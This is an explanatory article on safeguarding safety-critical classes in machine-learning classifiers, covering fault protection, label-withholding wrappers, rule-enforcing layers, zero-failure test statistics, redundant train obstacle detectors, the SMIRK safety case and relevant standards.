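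The method needs no retraining and adds only a few operations at each point. It didn't reduce accuracy in the tests, because no image produced values outside the recorded range unless there was a fault. An unusual scene on the road might produce such values without a fault, so engineers need to record the range under varied conditions. Some faults also produce infinite or undefined values, which the computer can detect but this method can't repair. The system must then repeat the calculation or use an alternative.

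### Grouping by vulnerability

Range supervision treats all classes the same, so Geissler and colleagues checked whether the errors it missed were the dangerous ones. They used a network that sorts traffic camera images into 11 classes, which they grouped into vulnerable road users, other road users and background. They counted an error as critical if the network put an object in a less vulnerable group than its true one, for example by classifying a pedestrian as a car or a car as background.

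Flipped weights mostly produced the label "car", the class with the most training images. Flipped activations mostly produced "background", which is always critical under this grouping. With range supervision, fewer than 41% of the remaining errors from flipped weights were critical, and fewer than 78% of those from flipped activations. These shares were similar to or lower than those without protection, so critical errors fell by at least roughly the same proportion as all errors. For example, setting values to zero prevented more than 99% of the cases in which a flipped weight turned a pedestrian into a car.

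Rahman, Laskar and Li, in *Investigating the impact of transient hardware faults on deep learning neural network* (2024), compared hardware faults with the errors that networks make without them. They tested 25 networks on two general image datasets, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and grouped the classes by how an automated car should react. The safety-relevant groups include people, large animals, two-wheelers, four-wheelers and large structures, while small animals and household objects are among the other groups. An error is critical if the network assigns an object from a safety-relevant group to any other group.

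The two groupings disagree about some confusions.

| Confusion | Geissler and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian as background or a tree | Critical | Critical |
| Pedestrian as bicycle | Not critical | Critical |
| Car as pedestrian | Not critical | Critical |
| Background or a tree as pedestrian | Not critical | Not critical |

Given the Tempe crash, the stricter treatment of mistaking a pedestrian for a bicycle seems right for a car that uses an object's class to predict its path. Neither grouping lists detecting a pedestrian on an empty road as a critical error, even though needless braking has injured people. Both groupings are useful for a first pass over a long class list, but they can't replace a hazard analysis of the system.

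### Hardware faults compared with ordinary errors

Rahman and colleagues found that 26% of the wrong labels caused by hardware faults were critical on ImageNet, and 37% on CIFAR-100. These shares are 4.1 and 2.3 times as high as among the networks' ordinary errors. They are higher because an ordinary error usually gives the label of a similar class, such as pear for an apple, while a flipped bit can change the label to almost any class.

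The comparison also held on average when the team merged all vehicles into one group or split the groups more finely. But with all vehicles merged, the critical share in one network was only 5%, no higher than among ordinary errors.

The factor of 4.1 applies only to errors that have already happened, so it does not measure the overall risk from hardware faults. Without any fault, the ImageNet networks mislabelled about 25% of images, and about 6% of those errors were critical, so 1.6% of all images had a critical error. A flipped bit changed the label in about 2% of cases, and 26% of those changes were critical, so 0.5% of flips caused a critical error. Even if a bit flipped every time a network classified an image, hardware faults would cause about a third as many critical errors as the networks' own inaccuracy.

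Real faults are far rarer than that. According to Rahman and colleagues, ISO 26262 requires the main chip of a self-driving car to have fewer than 10 soft-error failures per billion hours. At that limit, a million cars that each drive for an hour a day would together have fewer than four such failures a year. Engineers still need protection to meet the limit, because the part of the chip that runs the network could exceed it by itself. But a car that used camera A, which misses 40% of pedestrians, would gain much more from a better classifier than from this protection.

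Protection can also slow a network down. Rahman and colleagues cite methods that do so by up to 48%, even when nothing goes wrong. If only part of a network can be protected, their own tests suggest giving priority to the high exponent bits and the first and last layers. Flips in those bits caused most of the critical errors, and faults in those layers were more likely to cause critical errors than faults in the layers between.

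### Withholding a doubtful label

Most wrong labels occur while the computer is working correctly. A *safety wrapper* is software that surrounds a classifier, looks for signs that a label is wrong, and withholds the label if it finds any. The rest of the system can then detect that it has no reliable answer, which is usually easier to handle than a wrong answer.

*Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) tested several designs of this kind. In one test, a random forest classifier had to recognise attacks in records of network traffic, including kinds missing from its training data. The wrapper withheld a label if a separate check found the input suspicious or if the forest's highest class probability was below 0.8.

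| Result | Forest alone | Forest with wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label delivered | 87.7% | 75.2% |
| Wrong label delivered | 12.3% | 2.5% |
| Label withheld, would have been wrong | 0% | 9.8% |
| Label withheld, would have been correct | 0% | 12.5% |

The wrapper removed four fifths of the wrong labels but withheld more correct labels than wrong ones. On data about air and oil leaks in metro equipment, the same design withheld 12.6% of the labels, nearly all of them wrong, and left almost no wrong labels. The results on images were less encouraging. On photographs of flowers, only about 30% to 40% of the labels withheld by the more effective wrappers were wrong.

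A limit on the probability alone was unreliable, because classifiers differ in how high a probability they give their answers. On the network data, a limit of 0.8 withheld 62% of one classifier's labels but none of a decision tree's, because the tree always gives its answer a probability of 1.

Wrappers can combine several signs of doubt to get around this. *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli, 2023) describes SPROUT, which is designed for any kind of classifier and uses nine signs. They include how evenly the probabilities are spread over the classes, whether a second classifier agrees, and whether the most similar known examples get the same label. SPROUT also uses an *autoencoder*, a network that learns to compress and rebuild familiar inputs. If it rebuilds an input badly, the input probably differs from the training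 data.

SPROUT needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs, so engineers can add it to a product whose inner workings they don't know. But most of the nine measures need training data to set up, and some take extra computing time for every input. To compare an input with its ten nearest neighbours, for example, the wrapper has to run the original classifier on all ten.

### Why a withheld label needs a safe fallback

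A withheld label doesn't prevent an injury unless the system can do something safe without it. Suppose a car that only decides whether to brake for a pedestrian can also slow down until the next images make the answer clear. As before, a miss costs 100 and needless braking costs 4. Let slowing down cost $r$, whether or not somebody is there. If the probability of a pedestrian is $p$, the expected costs are

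$$\text{drive on: } 100p \qquad \text{brake: } 4(1-p) \qquad \text{slow down: } r$$

With $r = 1$, the car should drive on if $p$ is below 1%, brake if it is above 75%, and slow down in between. Driving on and braking have the same expected cost, about 3.8, when $p$ is 0.038. At any other $p$, one of them has a lower expected cost. So if the cost of slowing down is above 3.8, the car should never slow down, and withholding labels brings no benefit.

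Khokhar and colleagues describe how the fallback differs between industries. A car can leave a distant traffic sign unlabelled if it will recognise the sign soon enough to react. An uncertain pedestrian detector would probably have to trigger emergency braking, which is itself risky. Railway components are expected to report in regular cycles. If one stays silent for several cycles, the system treats it as broken and moves to a safe state. This scheme can easily handle a withheld label, although a train that stops too often is of little use. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so it has to keep flying safely without the label.

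None of these wrappers gives a safety-critical class extra protection by itself. In the camera test, a rule that withheld every doubtful label would also withhold many correct "pedestrian" labels, for which the car would have braked. It would be better to withhold only the labels that are dangerous when wrong. Suppose a wrapper withheld 600 of camera A's 6,751 "background" labels, including 50 of the 61 given to pedestrians and cyclists. Only 11 people would still be labelled as background, but the car would have to respond to 550 images with no pedestrian or cyclist. That might be acceptable if the car only slowed down slightly, but intolerable if it braked hard each time.

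When a wrapper withholds one classifier's label, a second classifier can take over, then a third, and so on. This design, called *recovery blocks*, can reduce the number of withheld labels. Khokhar and colleagues put the most cautious classifiers first. They also tried ending the sequence with one that never withholds an answer, but this brought back many of the errors that the wrappers had stopped. The method takes longest on the most doubtful inputs, when a car may have the least time. Disagreement in a vote among networks may also indicate doubt.

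With two classes, the system can also learn to treat a withheld answer as evidence of danger. In one design, a final classifier received the answers of several wrapped classifiers and learned that a withheld answer often meant an attack or a fault. It corrected some wrong answers instead of just withholding them. This approach favours the safety-critical class, but it doesn't work with many classes, because a withheld answer alone doesn't show which class is correct.

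### Correcting a suspected error

*Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (2026) goes further and replaces a suspect label with another one. Its method leaves the image network unchanged and adds two small classifiers, which see only the network's class probabilities:

1. The first estimates whether the network's label is wrong. If it finds no error, the label stands.
2. If it suspects an error, the second estimates whether the error is dangerous. For the medical images, that means a confusion between benign and malignant.
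3. If both suspicions apply, the method changes the label to the most probable class on the other side. A benign label becomes the most probable malignant one, or the reverse.

The two added classifiers take about 0.1 milliseconds per image and add less than 2% to the total time. The paper reports that dangerous errors fell by 34.1% on skin lesions and by 12.57% on prostate tissue. It counts both missed cancers and false alarms as dangerous, although a missed cancer is usually much worse.

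| Error | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Skin: malignant labelled benign | 67 | 70 |
| Skin: benign labelled malignant | 153 | 75 |
| Prostate: malignant labelled benign | 136 | 115 |
| Prostate: benign labelled malignant | 55 | 52 |

On skin lesions, the whole improvement came from fewer false alarms, and the number of missed cancers rose by three. If a missed cancer counts $s$ times as much as a false alarm, the correction is worthwhile only if

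$$70s + 75 < 67s + 153, \quad\text{that is,}\quad s < 26$$

An increase of three could easily be chance, but the apparent one-third reduction in dangerous errors is no evidence that the system finds more skin cancers. The prostate result is better, because missed cancers fell by 15% and false alarms also fell slightly.

The first added classifier is weak, with a Matthews correlation (1 for perfect predictions, 0 for random guessing) of 0.42 on skin lesions and 0.09 on prostate tissue. This may be partly because it learned from the network's probabilities on training images, and networks are usually more confident on those than on new images. The second classifier did much better, at 0.70 and 0.84.

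A simpler alternative is to train a network only to separate benign from malignant skin lesions. One such network was 89.4% accurate at this task, compared with 90.4% for the corrected system and 85.5% for the original network.

Engineers could favour the critical class by allowing corrections in only one direction, from "benign" to "malignant". The method then couldn't add missed cancers, but it could add false alarms, and it would lose the reduction from 153 to 75. The paper didn't test this version.

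### Enforcing rules on the order of classes

Sometimes engineers know in advance that a certain label would be wrong in a certain situation, so they don't have to guess from the probabilities. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (Leino, Fromherz and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. A network uses the positions, directions and speeds of two aircraft to score five pieces of advice: no change needed, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Under one rule, "no change needed" must not have the highest score if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

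Leino and colleagues add a final layer that enforces such rules. The layer checks which rules apply to the current input and leaves the scores unchanged if they already obey those rules. Otherwise, it searches for an order of the classes that satisfies every applicable rule and rearranges the existing scores to match. Suppose the network scores "no change needed" at 900 and "weak left" at 500 while another aircraft approaches head-on. The layer might swap the two scores so that the controlled aircraft turns left.

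The team proves that the output obeys the rules for every possible input, unless the rules contradict each other. When they do, the layer gives no answer, and the system needs a fallback, as it does for a withheld label. The layer keeps the network's first choice whenever the rules allow it, so it never turns a correct label into a wrong one as long as the rules never forbid the correct label.

The guarantee covers only what the rules state. A rule against "no change needed" doesn't specify whether the aircraft should turn left or right, so the layer could enforce the rule and still output the worse turn.

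Of 45 ACAS Xu networks, 36 violated at least one of the rules that applied to them. With the extra layer, all 36 satisfied their rules. The reported accuracy stayed at 100%, but the test labels came from the original networks, so this figure measures only agreement with the originals on the test points. A rival method that retrains the networks also made all 36 satisfy their rules, but its agreement with the originals was 94.4%.

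The layer added 0.26 to 0.82 milliseconds in the main tests. This delay depends on the rules and the number of classes, so a larger network doesn't increase it. However, many rules with several alternatives each can produce a very large number of combinations to search.

A rule that forbids one dangerous label and leaves the others alone is the most direct way to favour a safety-critical class. But the computer must be able to check from the input whether the rule applies, which is easy when the rule depends on distances or speeds. It can't check a rule such as "if the image shows a pedestrian, don't answer 'background'", because the classifier's task is to find out whether the image shows a pedestrian. A camera system would need a rule based on another sensor, such as one that forbids "background" whenever a distance sensor detects something solid in the lane ahead.

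### Detecting obstacles without a class

*Perception Simplex*, a design for automated cars by Bansal and colleagues, uses a second sensor in much this way. Neural networks detect and classify objects. A conventional algorithm also looks for obstacles of any class in the measurements from a *lidar*, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. If this algorithm finds an obstacle that the networks have missed and a collision is possible, the system intervenes, for example by braking.

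The lidar algorithm follows fixed geometric steps and has no learned weights, so Bansal and colleagues could analyse which obstacles it can and can't detect. Nobody has done a comparable analysis for the large networks that cars use. The guarantee for the lidar algorithm covers only whether it detects that an obstacle exists, and holds only within the limits Bansal and colleagues derived. They tested the full design in simulation.

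A simplified calculation shows why such limits depend on the sensor and the car's speed. Suppose the lidar's beams are 0.4 degrees apart vertically and the algorithm needs at least two of them to hit an obstacle. Braking at 7 m/s², a car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 14 metres to stop, ignoring reaction time. The beams are 10 centimetres apart at that distance, so at least two hit any obstacle 20 centimetres tall or more. At 130 km/h, the car needs 93 metres. The beams are then 65 centimetres apart, and only obstacles at least 1.3 metres tall are certain to be detected in time. A standing adult is tall enough, but a small child or a person lying on the road isn't. Engineers could respond with a better lidar or a lower speed limit.

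Within its limits, a detector like this helps with problems that a class list can't solve. It can detect a landslide as an obstacle even if the classifier has no class for landslides. It can also help the car avoid a wheelchair user whom the classifier mistakes for a static object. In Tempe, a system that braked for any solid object about to enter the car's path might have stopped the car in time.

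Safety-critical classes are still needed alongside an obstacle detector. The detector can find a person at the kerb, but only a class label or a long enough record of movement suggests whether that person is about to cross. It also can't recognise a red light or a speed limit. Skin lesion diagnosis has no equivalent of an obstacle detector. In the Waymo cases, flood water and closed lanes were dangerous even though no solid obstacle blocked the road.

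False alarms also lead engineers to reintroduce classes. A car that brakes for everything its lidar detects will brake needlessly for drifting plastic bags. If engineers add a filter that ignores harmless objects, "harmless object" becomes a safety-critical class, because the car will drive into anything wrongly given that label. Waymo's software gave the wooden pole in Phoenix a low damage score, and the car hit it.

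## Showing that the protection works

Whichever protection engineers choose, they have to show that the finished system misses instances of the safety-critical class rarely enough. The simplest evidence is a test in which it misses none of them.

### The zero-failure test

If a classifier misses a share $p$ of pedestrians, the chance that it recognises $n$ independently chosen pedestrians without a miss is $(1-p)^n$. For a miss rate of 1% and 299 pedestrians, that chance is just under 5%. A classifier that passes this test therefore either misses fewer than 1% of pedestrians or had the kind of luck that occurs less than one time in 20. In general, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate after $n$ tests without a miss is

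$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Miss rate to rule out | Pedestrians needed, with no miss | Images needed if 2% show a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | about 15,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 150,000 |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 150 million |

The figure of 299 examples in the order-statistic rule comes from the same arithmetic. The invented camera test had only 200 pedestrians, so even if the classifier had missed none of them, the upper bound on its miss rate would have been 1.5%.

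The zero-failure test often fails good classifiers. One that misses 0.5% of pedestrians, half the permitted 1%, has only a 22% chance of detecting all 299 pedestrians in the test. Engineers can reduce this risk by permitting one miss, but they then need 473 pedestrians, and they have to choose the number of permitted misses before they see the results.

A team also can't keep testing new versions until one passes. Suppose it tests 20 versions on fresh images, and each version misses exactly 1% of pedestrians. Each has about a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64%.

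### Which tests count

Images without a pedestrian don't count towards $n$, because the classifier can't miss a pedestrian in them. The images with pedestrians also have to come from the conditions in which the system will work. Wiesbrock argues that a test of train software supports a valid statistical claim only if engineers know how often each type of scene occurs in use. They should then draw test scenes according to those probabilities, instead of picking combinations to cover every type.

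Suppose a classifier recognises all 299 pedestrians in a test, but only ten of the images show dusk. With no misses in those ten, the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate at dusk is 26%. If a fifth of the pedestrians the car encounters are out at dusk, the classifier could be missing 5% of all pedestrians, five times the 1% limit it seemed to meet.

The tests must also be independent, and consecutive video frames usually aren't. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues) describes a system from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS in which ceiling cameras monitor the area around a robot arm. The arm has to stop when a person comes near but can keep working near an automated transport vehicle, so mistaking a person for a vehicle is a critical confusion.

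Kurzidem and colleagues' detector missed 1,897 of the 7,532 people in 2,520 test frames, or 25.2%. They had deliberately included difficult cases, such as people hidden behind boxes, so the rate in everyday use may be much lower. The target was fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. If the system combines nine consecutive frames and overlooks a person only when it misses them in all nine, the chance of overlooking that person is $0.2518^9$, or about four in a million. They conclude that nine frames would meet the target, but only if the frames are independent.

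*Persistent self-supervised learning principle* (2016), a study of obstacle avoidance by robots, includes a simple model of dependent frames. With probability $s$, the classifier just repeats its previous answer. Otherwise it decides afresh, with a miss rate of $m$. After one miss, the chance of another is

$$s + (1-s)\,m$$

With $m$ at 25.2% and $s$ at 0.5, the chance of missing a person in all nine frames rises from four in a million to 0.6%. With $s$ at 0.9, it is 13%. A high $s$ is realistic because someone crouching to tie a shoe, one of the cases the Fraunhofer detector missed, looks almost the same in every frame.

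Another weakness of the nine-frame calculation is that it compares a chance per group of frames with a limit per hour. Even with independent frames, the system would exceed the limit if people came near the arm three times an hour. The team also uses a conventional motion detector as a fallback, which should help unless the person keeps still.

### Driverless freight trains

Some limits on failure rates are so strict that testing them directly is impractical. Showing that a train fails dangerously less than once in ten million hours would take 30 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure, or about 3,400 years for a single train. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) instead combines tests of individual parts with a calculation for the whole system, using the example of a freight train with no driver or other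 staff on board.

The only error they count as safety-critical is reporting "no obstacle" when there is one. The highest rate they accept for this error is the one just mentioned, one in ten million per hour, which corresponds to SIL 3. They argue that a collision involving a freight train endangers fewer people than one involving a passenger train. This argument is less convincing if the obstacle is a bus on a level crossing.

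The system has three modules, and each module has two channels with separate cameras, processors and power supplies. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. A module reports an obstacle if either channel detects one, and the train brakes unless all three modules report a clear track. The train therefore drives on towards an obstacle only if all six channels miss it, apart from rare faults in the parts that compare their outputs.

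Gleirscher and colleagues assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles and that the channels' errors are independent. They also assume that the train meets an obstacle, or receives degraded images, twice a day.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both channels of a module miss | 0.04 × 0.04 | 0.0016 |
| All three modules miss | 0.0016³ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Dangerous failures per hour | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ × 2/24 | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

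The result is about 300 times better than the limit. A single module would have about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour, more than a thousand times too many. (The paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵, but Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the higher figure for the same inputs.)

The 4% is an assumption, but a plausible one, because Gleirscher and colleagues found no published detector that missed fewer than 2%. The calculation applies only to trains travelling at up to 120 km/h, because nobody had published reliable miss rates for camera systems on faster trains. Peleska and colleagues consider driverless high-speed passenger trains impossible to certify for now.

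The design also makes false alarms more likely, because any of the six channels can stop the train. If each channel independently raised a false alarm in one frame out of a million, at ten frames per second, the train would brake unnecessarily about once every five hours.

### Searching for overlooked obstacles

Gleirscher and colleagues also propose a test to estimate how often a channel misses obstacles. The network might always miss certain kinds of obstacle without anyone having noticed, so they search for these by dividing the possible input images according to the network's behaviour.

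Two obstacle images belong to the same region if one can change gradually into the other without the network's output changing. They belong to different regions if every gradual change from one to the other passes through images that the network labels "no obstacle". For the conventional channel, a region contains all images that make the program follow the same path through its code.

The test builds on the *coupon collector's problem*, which asks how many random draws it takes to collect every type of coupon at least once. If type $i$ turns up with probability $p_i$, the expected number of draws is

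$$E = \int_0^\infty \Big(1 - \prod_i \big(1 - e^{-p_i x}\big)\Big)\,dx$$

For 100 equally common types, it is about 519. Here the regions are the coupons, and the test has four steps:

1. The engineers draw random images from a large database of obstacles on tracks until every known region has turned up. They repeat this many times to estimate each region's probability.
2. They suppose that one more region exists, with probability $p_u$, and that the network misses every obstacle in it.
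3. They calculate how many draws it would take to find every region, including the supposed one, with high probability.
4. They make those draws. If no image falls outside the known regions, they conclude that no such region exists, or that it is rarer than $p_u$.

Peleska and colleagues add $p_u$ to the miss rate measured in the known regions, which gives a cautious estimate for the channel.

Gleirscher and colleagues prefer this test to plain random sampling, which needs enormous samples to confirm very low error rates, but their test needs them too. The chance that $n$ draws all miss the supposed region is $(1-p_u)^n$, the same expression as in the zero-failure test, so ruling out a region with a probability of one in a million again takes about three million images. The division into regions is still useful because it checks that the test has exercised every known part of the network's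 behaviour.

Plain sampling works well for a miss rate as high as 4%. With 6 misses among 300 independent obstacles, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is just under 4%. The very low hazard rate comes from multiplying six such miss rates.

The search is also limited to what the database contains. If the database has no picture of a landslide, no number of draws will reveal that the network misses landslides. Landslides may also be missing from the training images of all the networks, and then every one of them could overlook a landslide. A gap in only one channel would hardly matter. Even if every channel missed 5% of obstacles instead of 4%, the hazard rate would rise only to 1.3 × 10⁻⁹, provided the errors stayed independent.

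### Are six channels independent?

Some obstacles are simply harder to see than others, and that alone makes the channels' errors dependent. Suppose 2% of obstacles are hard to see, such as grey rocks at dusk, and each channel has a 50% chance of missing one. For all other obstacles, the chance is about 3%, so each channel still misses 4% on average. Even if the channels share no other weakness, the hazard rate is now

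$$\tfrac{2}{24} \times 0.02 \times 0.5^6 \approx 2.6 \times 10^{-5} \text{ per hour}$$

This is 260 times the limit.

Gleirscher and colleagues propose a test of whether a module's two channels are independent. Both channels label the same images, and a separate algorithm marks the pixels that determined each label. A chi-squared test then checks whether the two sets of marked pixels are statistically related. If they are, the engineers retrain the network or change its structure.

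Comparing the pixels that two detectors use seems to be the wrong way to check whether their misses are related. Two good detectors should both base their answer on the obstacle, so the pixels they use should be related even if their misses are not. Two detectors could also use different parts of the image and still both miss the same grey rock. And a statistical test that finds no relation doesn't prove there is none.

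Counting joint misses would be more direct. If two channels are independent and each misses 4% of obstacles, they should miss about 16 of the same obstacles in every 10,000. With the grey rocks, that count would rise to about 59, which would make the problem obvious. This check becomes impractical for all six channels together. To meet the limit, the whole system may miss only 1.2 obstacles in a million, and a zero-failure test of that rate would take about 2.5 million independent obstacles, so the assumption of independence is used instead.

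Bad weather can affect every camera at once. Gleirscher and colleagues expect at least one channel to detect that fog or snow has spoiled its images, and the train then makes an emergency stop. This plan is reasonable for dense fog, but thin fog that hides a distant rock and leaves the rest of the picture clear may be harder to detect.

The rail standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy as protection only against random hardware faults. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore rely on UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, for the part of the system that uses machine learning.

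### From a hazard to a requirement: SMIRK

A *safety case* is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the machine-learning part of SMIRK, an automatic emergency brake that runs only in a driving simulator. The simulated car drives on a country road in clear daylight at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

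The team's analysis found two hazards. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, which is very likely to be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It could also brake unnecessarily, which can be fatal too, and the driver can't prevent that. The team therefore required SMIRK to brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

In SMIRK, a radar detects objects, and a neural network decides from the camera image whether an object is a pedestrian. The network has to recognise every pedestrian whom the car would reach in less than four seconds. An autoencoder has to reject objects unlike those in the training data. The team turned these two requirements into numerical limits, and engineers from a different company tested them on images not used during development.

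| Requirement | Network alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise at least 93% within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Miss at most 7% within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1 false detections per 100 images within 80 m | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Two or more misses in at most 3% of five-frame sequences | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK needs the autoencoder because the network alone makes too many false detections. But the autoencoder also rejects real pedestrians, and it raised the number of misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 were images of one simulated figure, a male road worker. The training images showed two men and a woman in ordinary or business clothes, so the autoencoder probably rejected him because his work clothes differed from theirs. In operation, SMIRK also permanently ignores an object once the autoencoder has rejected it, so the share of people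 it fails to brake for could be higher than the share of images in which it misses them.

Whether SMIRK meets the requirement in the last row of the table depends on which limit applies. The paper's list of requirements permits two or more misses in only 1% of five-frame sequences, but its results use a limit of 3%. SMIRK's 2.3% is within the 3% limit but exceeds the 1% limit.

The team also calculated the miss rates in an unusual way, dividing the misses by all images, including those without a pedestrian. This makes little difference here because 94% of the images within 50 metres show a pedestrian, but it would be seriously misleading in a test with few pedestrians. Camera A missed 80 of 200 pedestrians, but that is only 0.8% of its 10,000 images, so by this measure it would easily meet a limit of 7%.

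The number of images also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The verification set has more than 200,000 images of pedestrians, but they show only three figures: the road worker, a woman in business clothes and a child. Even if SMIRK recognised all three perfectly, the upper bound on the share of figures it can't recognise would be 63%. The results were also weak for people entering or leaving the camera's view, as a pedestrian stepping into the road from the side may be. The network alone missed 16% of them, and SMIRK with the autoencoder missed 22%.

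Finally, the team tested the whole system. In 25 scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course, SMIRK always braked at the first opportunity and avoided 23 collisions. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 to 20 metres away. The car slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before one impact but hardly slowed before the other. SMIRK never braked for the cones, cubes and other shapes used as false obstacles.

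Twenty-five tests without a missed pedestrian leave an upper bound of 11% on the miss rate. Confirming the 7% limit would take 42 tests without a miss. The team repeated the scenarios with small random changes, but near-copies aren't independent tests. It had also chosen the 25 scenarios to cover every pair of conditions, such as a fast car and a distant child, rather than to reflect how often each scenario occurs. Scenarios chosen this way are good for finding faults but can't be used to estimate the miss rate in real use.

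The written argument follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York that produces 34 documents in six stages. Its main claim is that the pedestrian recognition software meets its safety requirements in the specified conditions. Its weakest point is the assumption that those requirements are right, because the team adapted the limits of 93% and 7% from earlier work instead of deriving them from an acceptable number of injuries. The Bremen calculation is stronger on this point because it starts from a tolerable rate of dangerous failures.

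SMIRK is still useful as an example, because Borg and colleagues published enough detail for others to find such problems. They state that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle.

### What standards require

The standards describe how to build such an argument but give little guidance on the numbers. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024 for road vehicles, sets out a cycle that Kurzidem and colleagues followed for their robot arm. Engineers define safety requirements, specify and collect data, choose a model, measure its performance and fix the weaknesses they find. They repeat these steps until they have enough evidence for a safety argument, then assess how much confidence to place in it.

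Kurzidem and colleagues warn that engineers can rarely collect enough test samples to rely on measured error rates alone. The argument should therefore also cover properties such as robustness. One of their example requirements is that a very small amount of image noise must not cause more than 0.01% new errors. They also advise against relying on average scores.

UL 4600 covers the safety case for a whole autonomous product and provides checklists. Gleirscher and colleagues point out that the standard sets no numerical requirements for integrity levels, so they had to take their limit from earlier research on trains.

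For industrial machines, Kurzidem and colleagues consider ISO/IEC TS 22440 the most promising upcoming document. It was still under development when they wrote, and engineers couldn't yet apply it. The existing machinery standards mostly require machine learning to be as safe as conventional software but give limited guidance on how to show that it is.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes a similar gap in the law. AI regulations require an assessment before a system goes into use but provide no technical method for it. Older rules for aircraft and medical software were written for programs that an assessor can inspect and understand, which isn't possible with a large neural network. The paper proposes two stages. The first sets an acceptable failure rate and the range of input changes that the system must tolerate. The second tests random samples from that range to check whether the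 system stays within that rate.

Separating the value judgement from the measurement makes sense, but the result covers only the chosen range of changes. It wouldn't have shown SMIRK's difficulty with the road worker unless somebody had thought to include work clothes.

### When the evidence expires

A test result applies to one trained network, one class list and one set of conditions. Engineers therefore have to retest every critical confusion after retraining the network. In the Bremen method, retraining also produces new regions, so engineers have to repeat all the test runs.

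The engineers can reuse their test images if nobody used them to train or choose the new network. But a team that studies its misses will want to collect similar images for training, which makes the old test easier to pass. A team that releases a new version every month and tests each one on new pedestrians needs about 36,000 pedestrians a year to rule out a miss rate of 0.1% each time. Changes to the surrounding software also matter. Waymo's problem with school buses appeared after a software update.

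A new class list can make the old labels useless. Suppose engineers split the class "person" into "pedestrian" and "wheelchair user", because the car should predict different movements for them. The old labels don't show which people used wheelchairs, so somebody has to relabel the images. If only two of the 299 people in the old test are wheelchair users, the upper bound on the miss rate for wheelchair users is 78%, even if the new classifier recognises both.

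Using a classifier in a new place can raise its miss rate even if the software stays the same. Suppose a classifier misses 0.1% of pedestrians by day and 5% at night. If 2% of the pedestrians it encounters are out at night, it misses 0.2% overall. In a city where that share is 20%, it misses 1.1%. Engineers can calculate this in advance if they measured the day and night rates separately and know the share of pedestrians out at night in the new place. They need new tests for conditions that the original tests didn't include, such as snow. Conditions can also change in the same place, as they did when e-scooters became common.

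ISO/PAS 8800 includes monitoring after the system goes into use. Misses are hard to monitor because a classifier that overlooks a pedestrian leaves no record of the miss. When a second sensor, such as lidar, detects a solid obstacle where the classifier reported background, the car can save the images for an engineer to check.
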